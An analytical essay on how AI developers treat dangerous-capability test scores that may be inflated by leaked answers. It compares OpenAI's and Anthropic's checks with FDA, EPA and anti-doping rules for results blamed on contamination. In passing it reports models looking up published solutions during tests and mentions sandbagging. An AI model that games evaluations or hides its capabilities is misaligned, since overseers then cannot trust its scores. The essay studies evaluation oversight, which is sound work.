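OpenAI was in this position in February 2025, when it rated the cybersecurity skills of deep research, the web-browsing model whose autonomy rating rested on a doubtful coding benchmark. OpenAI tested the model on more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, many of which had solutions online. The model attempted each challenge 16 times, and OpenAI reported the share it solved at least once in 12 attempts. OpenAI also reported single-attempt success rates before and after removing attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions.

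| Challenge level | 12 attempts, with browsing | 12 attempts, no browsing | One attempt, with browsing | One attempt, contaminated attempts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 92% | 82% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 91% | 55% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 70% | 47% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

Even with all the contaminated successes included, the scores in the first column fell below OpenAI's threshold for High risk. The scores without browsing, where the model could not look anything up, were enough for Medium. OpenAI could therefore rate the model Medium without settling how much the online solutions had helped. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Medium in cybersecurity.

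The same scores would not have shown whether the model had reached OpenAI's High threshold if the answer had depended on the suspect attempts. OpenAI did not publish that threshold, but if it had been 60% on the professional challenges, the model would have reached it with browsing (70%) and missed it without browsing (47%). People who wanted safeguards and people who wanted a release could each have cited a score that supported their position.

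The gap was wide partly because the model had 12 attempts at each challenge. If a model has a 10% chance of finding a published solution on each attempt, it has a 72% chance of finding one at least once in 12. A fairly rare kind of cheating can therefore account for many solved challenges. After OpenAI removed contaminated attempts, some challenges had fewer than 12 left, so it could not recalculate the 12-attempt scores and used single attempts for that comparison.

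After the contaminated attempts were removed, the scores with and without browsing were within the margin of error of each other, and OpenAI concluded that browsing had helped mainly through contamination. That is probably right, but deleting attempts can distort a score. A model may be most likely to search for a solution when it is stuck. Deleting those attempts, most of which would have failed without the search, makes the remaining success rate too high.

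Turning off browsing is not a perfect strict count either, because it also removes legitimate help. On an unpublished virology test, browsing improved deep research's score because the model found useful information, which an attacker could find too. Turning off browsing also doesn't prevent the model from using answers it memorized in training. On a published test of laboratory protocols, deep research scored 28% with browsing and 27% without. OpenAI took the small difference as a sign that contamination had little effect. The comparison supports that conclusion for answers found by browsing, but memorized answers would have raised both scores.

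Counting both ways removes contamination as an objection to a rule-out, but the model may still have scored low because the testers did not get it to perform at its best.

### Astra's perfect score

OpenAI's Astra model needed a different check because its suspect score was the maximum. OpenAI relied on several days of tests and expert assessments when it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The Critical designation followed on 1 September.

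Part of the evidence came from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a public benchmark built from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. For each flaw, a model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, and then has to turn the flaw into a working attack. The benchmark records 16 steps along the way, from running the faulty code to making the program run code of the attacker's choice (arbitrary code execution).

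In May 2026, Lee and Brumley gave nine models three attempts at each of 41 flaws, and only two models achieved code execution. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so on 18 flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on one, and only when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. Less than four months later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%.

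There was good reason to suspect contamination, because the flaws and written accounts of how to exploit them are public. Lee and Brumley's grader makes direct copying difficult by changing the memory layout on every run, so an attack that relies on a fixed address fails. They found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none earned credit. The models seemed to recall general techniques more than complete attacks, though Lee and Brumley did not claim to have ruled out memorization.

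OpenAI found that this protection can be bypassed. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to achieve code execution. Changing the memory layout can't stop this, because the attack really works. Such recall could help someone attack an outdated browser, but it provides little evidence about whether a model meets the Critical threshold, which concerns unreported flaws.

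After the perfect score, OpenAI cited contamination concerns and built a new version of the test with 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Sol's score was low because the test allowed only 300 turns (rounds of thinking and tool use) per attempt. When Sol hit fewer limits, it scored 11.5%, which is the fairer figure to compare with Astra's.

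### What the drop to 39% can show

The two tests use different scoring, so their results don't show that memory accounted for 61 of Astra's 100 points. On the public version, a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts achieves code execution, so a perfect average means that Astra did this at least once for each of the 41 flaws. The new version reports a rate of code execution instead.

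That rate is probably an average over repeated attempts, because 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8 flaws. All three published scores would fit ten attempts at each flaw, with 78 successes out of 200 for Astra, and 23 and 11 for Sol's two scores. If Astra had a 39% chance on each attempt at any flaw, it would exploit about 92% of the flaws at least once in five attempts. If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, its best-of-five score would still be about 39%. The change in scoring could therefore explain anywhere from none to most of the drop.

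The new items may also be harder. They require attacks that work on official Chrome releases, whereas the public version tests V8 outside the full browser. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions. If only 15 do, Astra's 39.0% would be 52% of the highest possible score.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results don't separate difficulty from memory, because Sol could also have seen the older flaws in training. Its score dropped from 78.5% to 11.5%, so both models lost more than 60 points. A better comparison would be a model trained before any of the flaws in either test became public. Its drop would come only from the scoring and the difficulty, so a larger drop in Astra's score would suggest memorization. However, such a model might be too weak to exploit anything, and would then score close to zero on both tests.

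Another way to keep the difficulty similar is to make each new item from an old one. Anthropic did this when it tested Mythos Preview on CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. Most of the questions and answers had appeared in the training data. Anthropic created 100 altered items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest, so that a memorized answer would be wrong. Mythos Preview and two rival models scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so Anthropic concluded that memorization had contributed little. The altered items could have been slightly easier, which would hide a small effect of memorization. This method suits questions about charts better than questions about software flaws, because changing a few words can't turn a real flaw into an equally difficult new one.

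The small number of items adds more uncertainty. If Astra always succeeded on some kinds of flaw and never on others, a 95% confidence interval around its score would run from about 18% to 60%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts would narrow the interval to between 32% and 46%. The right width is probably somewhere between those two. In its report on deep research, OpenAI warned that its usual error bars can be too narrow for very small tests, because they account for luck from one attempt to the next but not for which problems are on the test.

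Astra's lead over Sol is more certain than Astra's own score. The lead of 27.5 points is about twice its standard error even on the pessimistic assumption, and the comparison is more reliable because both models faced the same 20 flaws. The test is therefore good evidence that Astra is better than Sol at exploiting new flaws, but it could not have shown whether Astra was above or below a threshold of 30% or 50%.

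No such line seems to have existed. OpenAI published no pass mark for either version of ExploitBench or for any other cybersecurity test in Astra's system card, though the card gives indicative thresholds for the biology tests, such as 31% on a virology test. OpenAI had alarm lines for its older hacking tests but retired those tests because models had saturated them.

Without a pass mark, the 39% score could have supported either decision. A company that wanted a lower rating could have attributed the perfect score mostly to memorization and pointed to the 61-point drop. OpenAI emphasized Astra's large lead over Sol and treated the result as support for the Critical designation. That was the better reading, but no rule required it. OpenAI also chose the new test's items, scoring and limits after seeing the score it was checking.

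### Flaws that nobody had published

The strongest evidence from the retest was that Astra, while working on the 20 known flaws, discovered two previously unknown ones and used them in its attacks. The score did not measure this. Astra could not have memorized a published solution to either flaw. Finding and exploiting unknown flaws is also much closer to OpenAI's definition of Critical than exploiting a known flaw with access to the patch.

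OpenAI tested this ability more directly in expert-led trials on a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

In the browser trial, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so the attack showed less about Astra's ability than it first seemed to. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system trial, Astra needed less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

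These trials avoid the main weakness of a benchmark, because no answer existed for the model to remember or look up. But there were only two targets, and OpenAI's definition requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, which may explain part of the difference.

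OpenAI therefore had strong evidence for the designation but not proof. Acting on that evidence was reasonable because a miss at the Critical level could do a lot of harm. Doing so also had consequences. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and it initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports.

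OpenAI doubted a high score but investigated it instead of discounting it post hoc, and ended up rating Astra higher than its predecessor. The precautions OpenAI took in August made the investigation safer because Astra was already under stricter controls while the testers worked. If OpenAI had waited for an uncontaminated score before acting, Astra would have had weaker controls for more than three weeks.

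### Removing suspect items

A developer that has no new test problems can remove the suspect ones from the old test and score the rest. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview on three versions of the SWE-bench programming test (Verified, Multilingual and Pro), with about 1,500 problems in total.

Anthropic used a Claude model as an auditor to compare each solution with the official one and estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the tested model had reproduced the official solution from memory. The auditor treated identical code as evidence when other approaches would have worked, along with distinctive comments copied word for word. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer's solution would have. A separate automatic check looked for long matches between comments.

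Anthropic applied both checks to every attempt by Mythos Preview and the earlier models in the comparison. If any model's attempt at a problem looked memorized, Anthropic removed that problem for all the models. It then recalculated the scores at every possible cutoff, from removing only the most obvious cases to removing almost every problem.

Anthropic chose a cutoff of 0.7 to catch as much memorization as possible, and at that cutoff the filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each test. Mythos Preview had led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on Multilingual, and the removal shrank those leads by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every cutoff that left at least about 30 problems. With fewer problems, the results became erratic. Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement.

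That conclusion is convincing because it doesn't depend on one favorable cutoff. But it is about the difference between models, and a threshold decision depends on one model's score. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that the improvement was real. If it had applied the same method to an alarming result on a hazard test, it would have had an interest in finding a large drop in the score.

Comparing a filtered score with the original alarm line can give the wrong result when the removed questions are easier or harder than the rest. Suppose the alarm line is 60% and a model would have answered 122 of the 200 questions correctly without any leak, a clean score of 61%. The 30 leaked questions are easy, and the model would have got 27 of them right anyway. Removing them leaves 95 correct answers out of 170, or 55.9%. This filtered score is below the line, so the developer misses a true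 crossing.

If the leaked questions are hard, the error reverses. Suppose the clean score is 57%, or 114 correct answers, with only six of them on the leaked questions. The model then gets 108 of the other 170 right, or 63.5%, so removing the leaked questions does not correct a false alarm.

The developer can avoid both errors by adjusting the line for the remaining questions. If the 60% line came from the average score of human experts, the developer can recalculate that average on the same 170 questions. In the example with easy leaks, experts who also got 27 of the 30 leaked questions right would have got 93 of the other 170 right, or 54.7%. The model's 55.9% would still cross the line. This method requires the experts' results on each question, and it doesn't work for a line chosen by judgment alone.

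In Anthropic's tests, the removed problems seem to have been harder than average. As Anthropic loosened the filter and put flagged problems back, Mythos Preview's score stayed about the same while the earlier models' scores fell. Anthropic considered this consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some difficult problems that the earlier models could not solve. Esposito and Zhang expected leaked items to be mostly easy, but the auditor may have found more of the hard ones because memorized answers are easier to spot when a problem is long and complicated. A simple problem often has one obvious solution, which looks the same whether a model remembered it or worked it out.

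The auditor can also flag a problem that the model could have solved unaided. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested a solution, and only then seemed to recall the official answer. Its final code contained exactly the same helper functions as the official solution. Removing that problem would probably remove a real success. The filter is also more likely to flag successes than failures, because an answer that matches the official solution is usually correct. On a hazard test, this could push the score too low.

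Some tests are too contaminated to repair. Anthropic found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test that combines text with pictures, in its training data. It could not easily create equivalent questions for most of the test, so it left the result out of its report. Omitting a score is harmless when the test only measures how good a product is. But if a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities crossed the danger threshold, omitting it would mean dismissing evidence that the model may be dangerous.

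### Cost, speed and room for choice

| Check | Extra work | Likely time | Choices left once the score is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count both ways | None for the generous score; a review of suspect attempts for the strict one | Minutes to days | None if the generous score is below the line; otherwise, what counts as suspect |
| Retest on fresh items | Finding or writing items, running the model again and sometimes expert supervision | Weeks | Items, scoring, limits and pass mark |
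| Remove suspect items | An audit of every answer | Days | Detection method, cutoff and whether to adjust the line |

The times are rough estimates because neither company published a schedule for its checks. OpenAI's new test includes flaws from as late as August, and the company reported the results on 1 September, so it must have finished the test quickly.

Running the model again is fairly cheap. Lee and Brumley paid an average of about $204 per attempt for Mythos Preview, the most expensive model they tested. At that price, ten attempts at each of 20 flaws would cost about $41,000, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a major release. Suitable test items are harder to get. OpenAI's test has 20 flaws from about three months, so collecting 200 similar flaws at that rate might take more than two years. By then, many of the older flaws would be in new models' training data.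 A developer can avoid the wait only if it already has a sealed reserve of equivalent items.

Counting both ways takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it first. If both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, that can settle the matter. If they don't, a retest usually provides better evidence than removing items, because it tests the model on material it can't have memorized. Removing items is most useful when the test is large and the developer can reliably identify leaks and knows how a reference group did on the remaining questions.

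The retest leaves the most room for choice. Sol's score on the new ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5% when OpenAI loosened the limits, with the same model and the same flaws. If the threshold had been 10%, that decision alone would have moved Sol across it. Removing items leaves fewer choices, and Anthropic reduced them further by publishing the results for every cutoff. But if a hazard score were above the threshold at some cutoffs and below it at others, someone would still have to pick a cutoff, already knowing which ones would allow the release.

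## How other regulators treat results blamed on contamination

Others besides AI developers have reason to blame unwelcome results on contamination. Drug companies do it when a batch fails a test, US states when smoke pushes air pollution over a legal limit, and athletes when a banned drug turns up in their urine. Disputes over drug batches are usually about whether the measurement was right. In air quality and sport, both sides usually accept the measurement and argue about what caused it. A leaked AI test is closer to a dispute over a drug batch, because the leak puts the score in doubt.

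### Failed tests of medicines

Before a company can sell a batch of medicine in the United States, it has to test samples from the batch. The rules for a tablet might require each sample to contain between 90% and 110% of the labeled dose. A result outside that range is called "out of specification". The company must reject finished products that fail to meet their standards, so such a result can lose it money.

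Federal regulations require the company to investigate every such result, even if it has already decided to throw the batch away, because the same fault may affect other batches. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to investigate in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). The guidance isn't binding, but many of the regulations it cites are.

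The investigation starts in the laboratory. The analyst keeps the test solutions, and a supervisor checks the calculations, instruments and chemicals without assuming a cause. If they suspect an instrument failed briefly, they can run the same solution through it again. The company may throw out the result only if someone observed and documented an event during the test that can reasonably be judged to have caused the failure.

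The FDA also wants analysts to stop a test as soon as they know they have made an obvious mistake, such as spilling a solution, rather than finish it to see the result. Otherwise, an analyst could keep a passing result and mention the spill only if the result was a failure.

If the laboratory check finds no clear error, the company's quality unit, which approves or rejects batches, leads a wider investigation under a procedure written beforehand. The unit reviews how the company made the batch and often orders more tests.

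### Why the number of retests needs a limit

FDA inspectors have found companies that repeated a test until they got a pass and then ignored the failures, a practice known as "testing into compliance". If a defective batch has a 20% chance of passing any one test, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tests and an 89% chance in ten.

The FDA tells companies to set the maximum number of retests in advance and not to change it in response to the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the last allowed retest, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. Passing retests cancel the original failure only if the company has found an error in the first test. If it hasn't, the quality unit has to consider every result.

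Averaging a failing result with retests can hide the failure. The FDA gives two examples in which the lower limit is 90%. In one, a first result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% average 90%, which would pass, although the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. In the other, results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they vary so much that the test may not be reliable. Averaging is acceptable when the written test method calls for a set number of repeat measurements. A company can't start averaging during an investigation to make a failed batch pass.

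A company also may not discard a chemical result just because it is far from the others. A statistical test can show that a result is unusual but not why.

A batch can sometimes be released despite a single unexplained failure. In another of the FDA's examples, a batch tests at 89.5%, and seven retests all fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. The investigators find no laboratory error, but they also find nothing wrong with production, and the batch's other tests agree with the retests. The quality unit might then conclude that the 89.5% was wrong and release the batch. The FDA asks it to err on the side of caution in such cases.

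### The Barr ruling

Much of this approach goes back to *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1993), in which a federal court in New Jersey had to decide what a failed test means. Barr made 60 drug products, and FDA inspectors had criticized its testing since 1989. The government argued that a batch failed after one failing result unless the company could invalidate that result. Barr argued that a batch failed only if further testing confirmed the result.

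Judge Wolin called the government's view extreme, since it would condemn a batch if one tablet in a million failed, but he also rejected Barr's procedure for chemical tests. When a laboratory check was inconclusive, Barr had two more analysts retest the sample, and it released the batch if both retests and the average of all three results were within the limits. A first result of 89% followed by two retests at 91% would have passed. Even the statistician who testified for Barr said that two good retests were not enough to discard a failing result.

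The judge was stricter still about resampling, in which a company goes back to the batch for new material. He allowed it in a few situations, such as when there was evidence, not just suspicion, that the original sample was unrepresentative. Barr had released some batches that failed both the first test and the retests, because a new sample then passed. The judge ordered Barr to recall those batches and to stop distributing 24 products until it had shown that its manufacturing processes were reliable.

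However, the judge would not set a fixed number of retests for every case. He thought the right number depended on the type of test and the product's history, and he accepted that a laboratory can't always find the cause of an analyst's error. A company could use its judgment, but it had to decide in advance when testing would stop.

Strict rules for failed tests can penalize good batches, because some of them fail. According to BioPharm International, it is plausible that 5% of tests will fall outside their limits even when the product meets its specifications. Strictness can also discourage testing. The Pink Sheet's *QC LAB DATA MUST BE KEPT AND INVESTIGATIONS DOCUMENTED* reports a warning from Joel Davis, a former FDA compliance official, that companies might drop extra tests they didn't need for release if the agency applied the Barr principles too rigidly. This objection is stronger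 for AI developers, who choose many of their own tests and could respond to strict rules by running fewer.

### Contamination with no known source

Companies still blame contamination that they can't trace. *Liebel-Flarsheim Company LLC* (2025), an FDA warning letter, describes a maker of sterile drugs whose products had failed tests for endotoxins, toxic bacterial remains that can survive sterilization. In one case the company first found no cause. It then prepared new dilutions, which passed, and concluded that "accidental cross-contamination" of the first dilution had caused the failure, though it never identified the source. It gave extra training to the analyst, whom its own investigation had initially cleared.

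For two other lots, the first retests confirmed the failures. The company excluded those retests, saying they had not been done according to procedure, then relied on later ones that passed. It released all these lots for sale in the United States.

For another failure, the company named materials as the most probable cause. The FDA objected that the company hadn't tested whether the suspected materials would reproduce the failure. The agency asked for an independent review of every failed result the company had invalidated for products still on the US market and within their expiry dates.

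*FDA warning letters target two firms in India for GMP violations* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that a sample from one of the firms, Cdymax, contained an unknown substance, and that all four retests of the original preparations found it too. Cdymax then made fresh preparations, which passed, and discarded all the earlier results, suggesting that the sample solution might have become contaminated. The FDA replied that Cdymax had identified neither the contaminant nor its origin, and that without a definite laboratory error, the company should have investigated its manufacturing.

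In a letter, the FDA (2025) criticized a testing laboratory for blaming each of nine failed sterility tests in 2024 on "environmental contamination" without adequate support.

At one plant run by the drug maker Lupin, staff invalidated 134 of the 139 initial failures (96%) from 2015 and 2016, according to RAPS, an organization for regulatory professionals. Laboratory error should be fairly rare, so a plant that blames it almost every time either has a poor laboratory or is not investigating properly, though this doesn't prove that any particular batch was bad. These letters show that the ban on testing into compliance hasn't ended the practice, more than 30 years after the Barr ruling. They describe only companies the FDA caught, so they can't show how common it is.

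### Smoke in the air-quality record

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for air pollutants such as ozone and fine particles. If an area exceeds a limit, the EPA can designate it as "nonattainment", and the state then has to plan how to clean up the air. Under the Exceptional Events Rule, a state can ask the EPA to disregard readings caused by events the state couldn't reasonably control, including wildfires, dust storms and volcanic activity. The EPA explained when it first proposed the rule that a successful request can spare an area a nonattainment designation or a more serious classification.

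Excluding a few days of readings can change whether an area meets the ozone standard. An area meets it if the fourth-highest daily reading of each year, averaged over three years, is no more than 70 parts per billion. Suppose those readings are 69, 70 and 74, which average 71. If the EPA excludes two smoky days from the third year and that year's fourth-highest reading falls to 71, the average becomes 70 and the area meets the standard.

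The state has to make its case in a written demonstration. Under the definition in the EPA's *Proposed Revisions to the Exceptional Events Rule* (2016), the event must have a "clear causal relationship" with the high reading. The event must also have been either natural or a human activity unlikely to recur in the same place, and it must not have been reasonably controllable or preventable. States support their claims partly by comparing the reading with the monitor's historical record. The public can comment on the demonstration, and the reading counts unless the EPA agrees to exclude it.

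Even then, the EPA excludes the reading only from certain regulatory decisions. The Clean Air Act still requires states to protect public health whatever the source of the pollution, according to slides presented to NACAA (2023), an association of air agencies. The final revised rule, *Treatment of Data Influenced by Exceptional Events* (EPA, 2016), also introduced mitigation requirements for areas where such events recur.

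The 2016 revision also changed what a state has to prove. The 2007 rule required states to show that there would have been no violation "but for" the event. The EPA proposed to drop that test and rely more directly on the law's requirement of a clear causal relationship. The environmental groups NRDC and Sierra Club (2016) were among those who objected.

The difference matters when the air would have been too dirty even without smoke. If smoke accounts for 4 of the 76 parts per billion in a reading, the reading without it would have been 72, still above the limit of 70. A state couldn't pass the "but for" test with that reading, but it might still argue that the smoke had a clear causal role. Similarly, the model in the AI example crosses the threshold both with leaked answers, when it scores 63%, and without them, when it scores 61%. Anyone who asks only whether contamination affected the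 score would wrongly discard that result.

It is hard to say how often exclusions have turned a failing area into a passing one. In its public overview of the rule, *Treatment of Air Quality Monitoring Data Influenced by Exceptional Events*, the EPA promises full disclosure of the data but does not say how often this has happened. Detroit is one clear case. In 2023 the EPA accepted Michigan's argument that wildfire smoke had raised ozone readings there in June 2022. It excluded those readings and found that the area met the ozone standard. The Sierra Club challenged the decision in court.

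Industry has complained that exclusions are too hard to get. AGC (2012), a construction trade association, called the demonstrations costly and complicated, and its members in western states said the EPA was slow and inconsistent. The rule has since changed, and the EPA now offers templates and modeling tools. A legal article from Spencer Fane (2025) predicts that states will use better models to request more exclusions, including for distant fires. The farther away a fire is, the harder it is to blame its smoke with confidence, because more can affect the air along the way.

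Both complaints can be right, because a demanding procedure will reject some valid claims and states will mostly spend money on claims that could change their legal status. States don't have the same reason to look for errors that made their air seem cleaner than it was.

### Contaminated products in sport

Athletes face a heavier burden of proof. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes the World Anti-Doping Code, which sports federations and national agencies apply. Under the 2021 version, an athlete commits a violation if a banned substance is in their sample, even if they took it by accident. The anti-doping organization has to prove that the substance was there, but it can rely on a presumption that an accredited laboratory did its work properly. An athlete who blames contamination has to show that it is more likely than not the explanation.

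Proving contamination reduces the penalty but doesn't erase the violation. The Code defines a contaminated product as one that contains a banned substance that neither the label nor a reasonable internet search would reveal. An athlete who took one without significant fault can receive anything from a reprimand to a two-year ban. An athlete with no fault receives no ban, but still loses the result from the competition where the test took place.

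The athlete must also be provisionally suspended while the case is pending, unless the substance is on a list of those more likely to have an innocent explanation. A hearing panel can lift the suspension if the athlete persuades it that a contaminated product was probably involved. An accusation therefore has consequences before anyone has settled the cause, much as OpenAI placed controls on Astra while its testers were still working.

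WADA has also dealt with some common sources of contamination in advance, by setting minimum reporting levels. For example, athletes can absorb traces of the drug clenbuterol from meat, because some farmers give it to livestock. Since June 2021, laboratories have reported clenbuterol below 5 nanograms per milliliter as an "atypical finding", which leads to an investigation, instead of as a positive test. The limit applies to everyone, and WADA set it before knowing whose samples would fall below it. It will also benefit some athletes who took clenbuterol deliberately but whose levels have since dropped.

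### The 23 Chinese swimmers

In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers at a national meet tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug. In June, China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, concluded that they had swallowed it unknowingly in food from their hotel, where investigators had found traces of it in the kitchen. CHINADA imposed no provisional suspensions, found no violation and published nothing. WADA reviewed the file and decided not to appeal. Several of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics weeks later. The public learned of the tests only in April 2024, when the German broadcaster ARD and *The New York Times* reported them.

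WADA had good reasons to find the contamination explanation plausible. The amounts of the drug were very small, and the swimmers came from different regional teams but had stayed at the same hotel. Some tested both positive and negative within a short period, which didn't fit a normal course of doping. WADA said its scientists and outside lawyers had found no basis for an appeal. Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor whom WADA appointed to review its conduct, found that WADA had not favored China and that its decision not to appeal was reasonable.

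Critics, led by the US Anti-Doping Agency, pointed out that nobody had explained how a prescription heart drug got into a hotel kitchen. Investigators had looked for traces there more than two months after the tests. The critics also argued that CHINADA had ignored the Code. They said it should have provisionally suspended the swimmers and, even if it then accepted that they were not at fault, recorded violations, canceled their results from the meet and published the decisions.

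The swimmers may well have been innocent on the available evidence, but the process was weak. The evidence doesn't show how the drug reached the kitchen. The FDA put that kind of question to Cdymax, and a contested hearing could have examined it while witnesses' memories were fresh. By 2024 that was no longer possible. Cottier's review could assess whether WADA had acted reasonably, but WADA had chosen him, so its critics were unlikely to accept his conclusion. Secrecy also hurt the swimmers. Eleven of them competed at the Paris Olympics that summer under public suspicion about a case they thought had ended three years earlier.

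Publicity can also harm an innocent athlete, who may lose sponsors and reputation as soon as a positive test becomes known. The Code therefore restricts what an agency can publish when it finds no violation. But that protection depends on the agency reaching the right finding, and here the same agency investigated the case, decided it and kept it private.

### Who proves, who decides and who finds out

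| | Medicines | Air quality | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove contamination | The company | The state | The athlete |
| What applies meanwhile | The company can't release the batch until it has resolved the failure | The reading counts | A provisional suspension, for many substances |
| Who decides | The company's quality unit, subject to FDA inspection | The EPA | An anti-doping agency or hearing panel, with a right of appeal |
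| What becomes public | Usually nothing, unless the FDA publishes a warning letter | The data and the state's demonstration | Violations, but usually not cases that end without one |

In all three systems, the party that wants to set aside a result has to prove its explanation, and the unfavorable result has some effect in the meantime. The reverse happens when an AI developer points out that nobody has ruled out a leak and goes ahead with a release. The standard of proof varies. An athlete only needs to show that contamination was more likely than not, while the FDA expects a company to document the event that spoiled the test.

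Medicines are the closest match to AI in who decides, because the company judges its own product. This is tolerable because the company has to keep all its data, including the results it rejected, and FDA inspectors can examine them. The Lupin figure came from an inspection. If a drug already on the market fails a test, the company generally has three working days to tell the FDA, unless it finds in that time that the result was invalid. AI developers rarely face comparable oversight, although some invite outside reviewers such as METR.

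When the EPA excludes a smoky day under the air-quality rule, it excuses the state from blame without denying that people breathed dangerous smoke. An AI developer that sets aside a crossing usually makes a stronger claim, that the model probably lacks the dangerous capability. The developer therefore needs evidence about the model's ability, not just a good explanation of how the leak happened.

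### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The biggest difference is that a chemical sample has a settled method of measurement. A drug company must show that its test is accurate and reproducible and responds to the right substance. The company also knows how much results normally vary. Two portions of a well-mixed sample should give nearly the same result, so seven retests around 99% are strong evidence against a first result of 89.5%.

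Nobody has a comparable method for measuring whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Suppose a model scores 63% on 200 questions that may have leaked and 55% on 200 new ones. The leak could explain the eight-point drop, but so could harder questions or chance, since the difference has a standard error of almost five points. The developer would have to show that the two tests are equally difficult before treating the second score as a retest in the FDA's sense.

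A chemist uses up the sample but can repeat the method as often as necessary. An AI developer can keep an exact copy of a model indefinitely, but a test loses its value once the answers leak, and rerunning it will mostly reproduce the same inflated score. For AI, someone therefore has to control which new questions the developer uses as well as limit the number of retests. Otherwise, the developer could look for an easier or harder set of questions to get the score it wants, instead of repeating a test until it gets a lucky result.

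A drug's limits are also part of the legal standard, so a batch with a confirmed result of 89.5% has failed by definition. The 60% line in an AI test is only a warning sign. If a model has a sound score of 63% but the developer has better evidence from other sources, such as expert-led trials, it can reasonably find that the model is below the capability threshold. That argument is about what the test can show and doesn't depend on contamination.

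The FDA's demand for a documented cause would also have different effects in AI testing. A laboratory can often find a spilled solution or a broken instrument. When an AI model looks up an answer during a test, the logs may provide equally good evidence. But when a model may have memorized answers in training, a developer can seldom show that this caused it to cross the threshold. Under the FDA's standard, most of those suspect crossings would stand, and some would be false alarms. In the 100-model example, letting them stand did much less harm than dismissing half of them.

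Drug inspectors also have more cases to examine than AI reviewers do yet. At a plant that tests hundreds of batches, 134 dismissals out of 139 stand out. A developer that releases a handful of major models a year might face only one or two disputed crossings, and if it dismissed two, an outsider couldn't tell whether it was biased or right both times.

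## Rules to fix before the test is run

If a developer dismisses only one or two crossings, outsiders can learn very little from its record. They can still check whether the developer followed a procedure it wrote down before it knew the score. The largest AI developers don't appear to have published such a procedure for contaminated results, and neither European nor Californian rules clearly require one.

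### What binds developers now

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve AI developers that have published policies on severe risks. The current policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear to have no rule for contaminated results.

OpenAI's closest rule is its approach to sandbagging. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI suggests finding a test method that overcomes this or using a "conservative upper bound" for the model's ability. This treats a doubtful low score with caution, but OpenAI has no equivalent rule for a score that may be too high, so its Safety Advisory Group has to weigh that problem case by case. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, including any decisive context. That should cover a decision to dismiss a threshold crossing because of a leak, although OpenAI can summarize or redact what it publishes.

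OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, reports that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they did. This describes past decisions and doesn't commit the company to doing the same in future.

Anthropic no longer names in advance the tests that will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so it has no fixed results to which a contamination rule could apply. But it could enforce such a rule through a review it already commissions about once a year, in which a third party checks whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. The reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right, and compliance with a pre-registered rule would be checked the same way.

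Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level of capability. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff respond to an alert by assessing how close the model is to the critical level and drawing up a plan. If they judge the risk acceptable and the model still far from that level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

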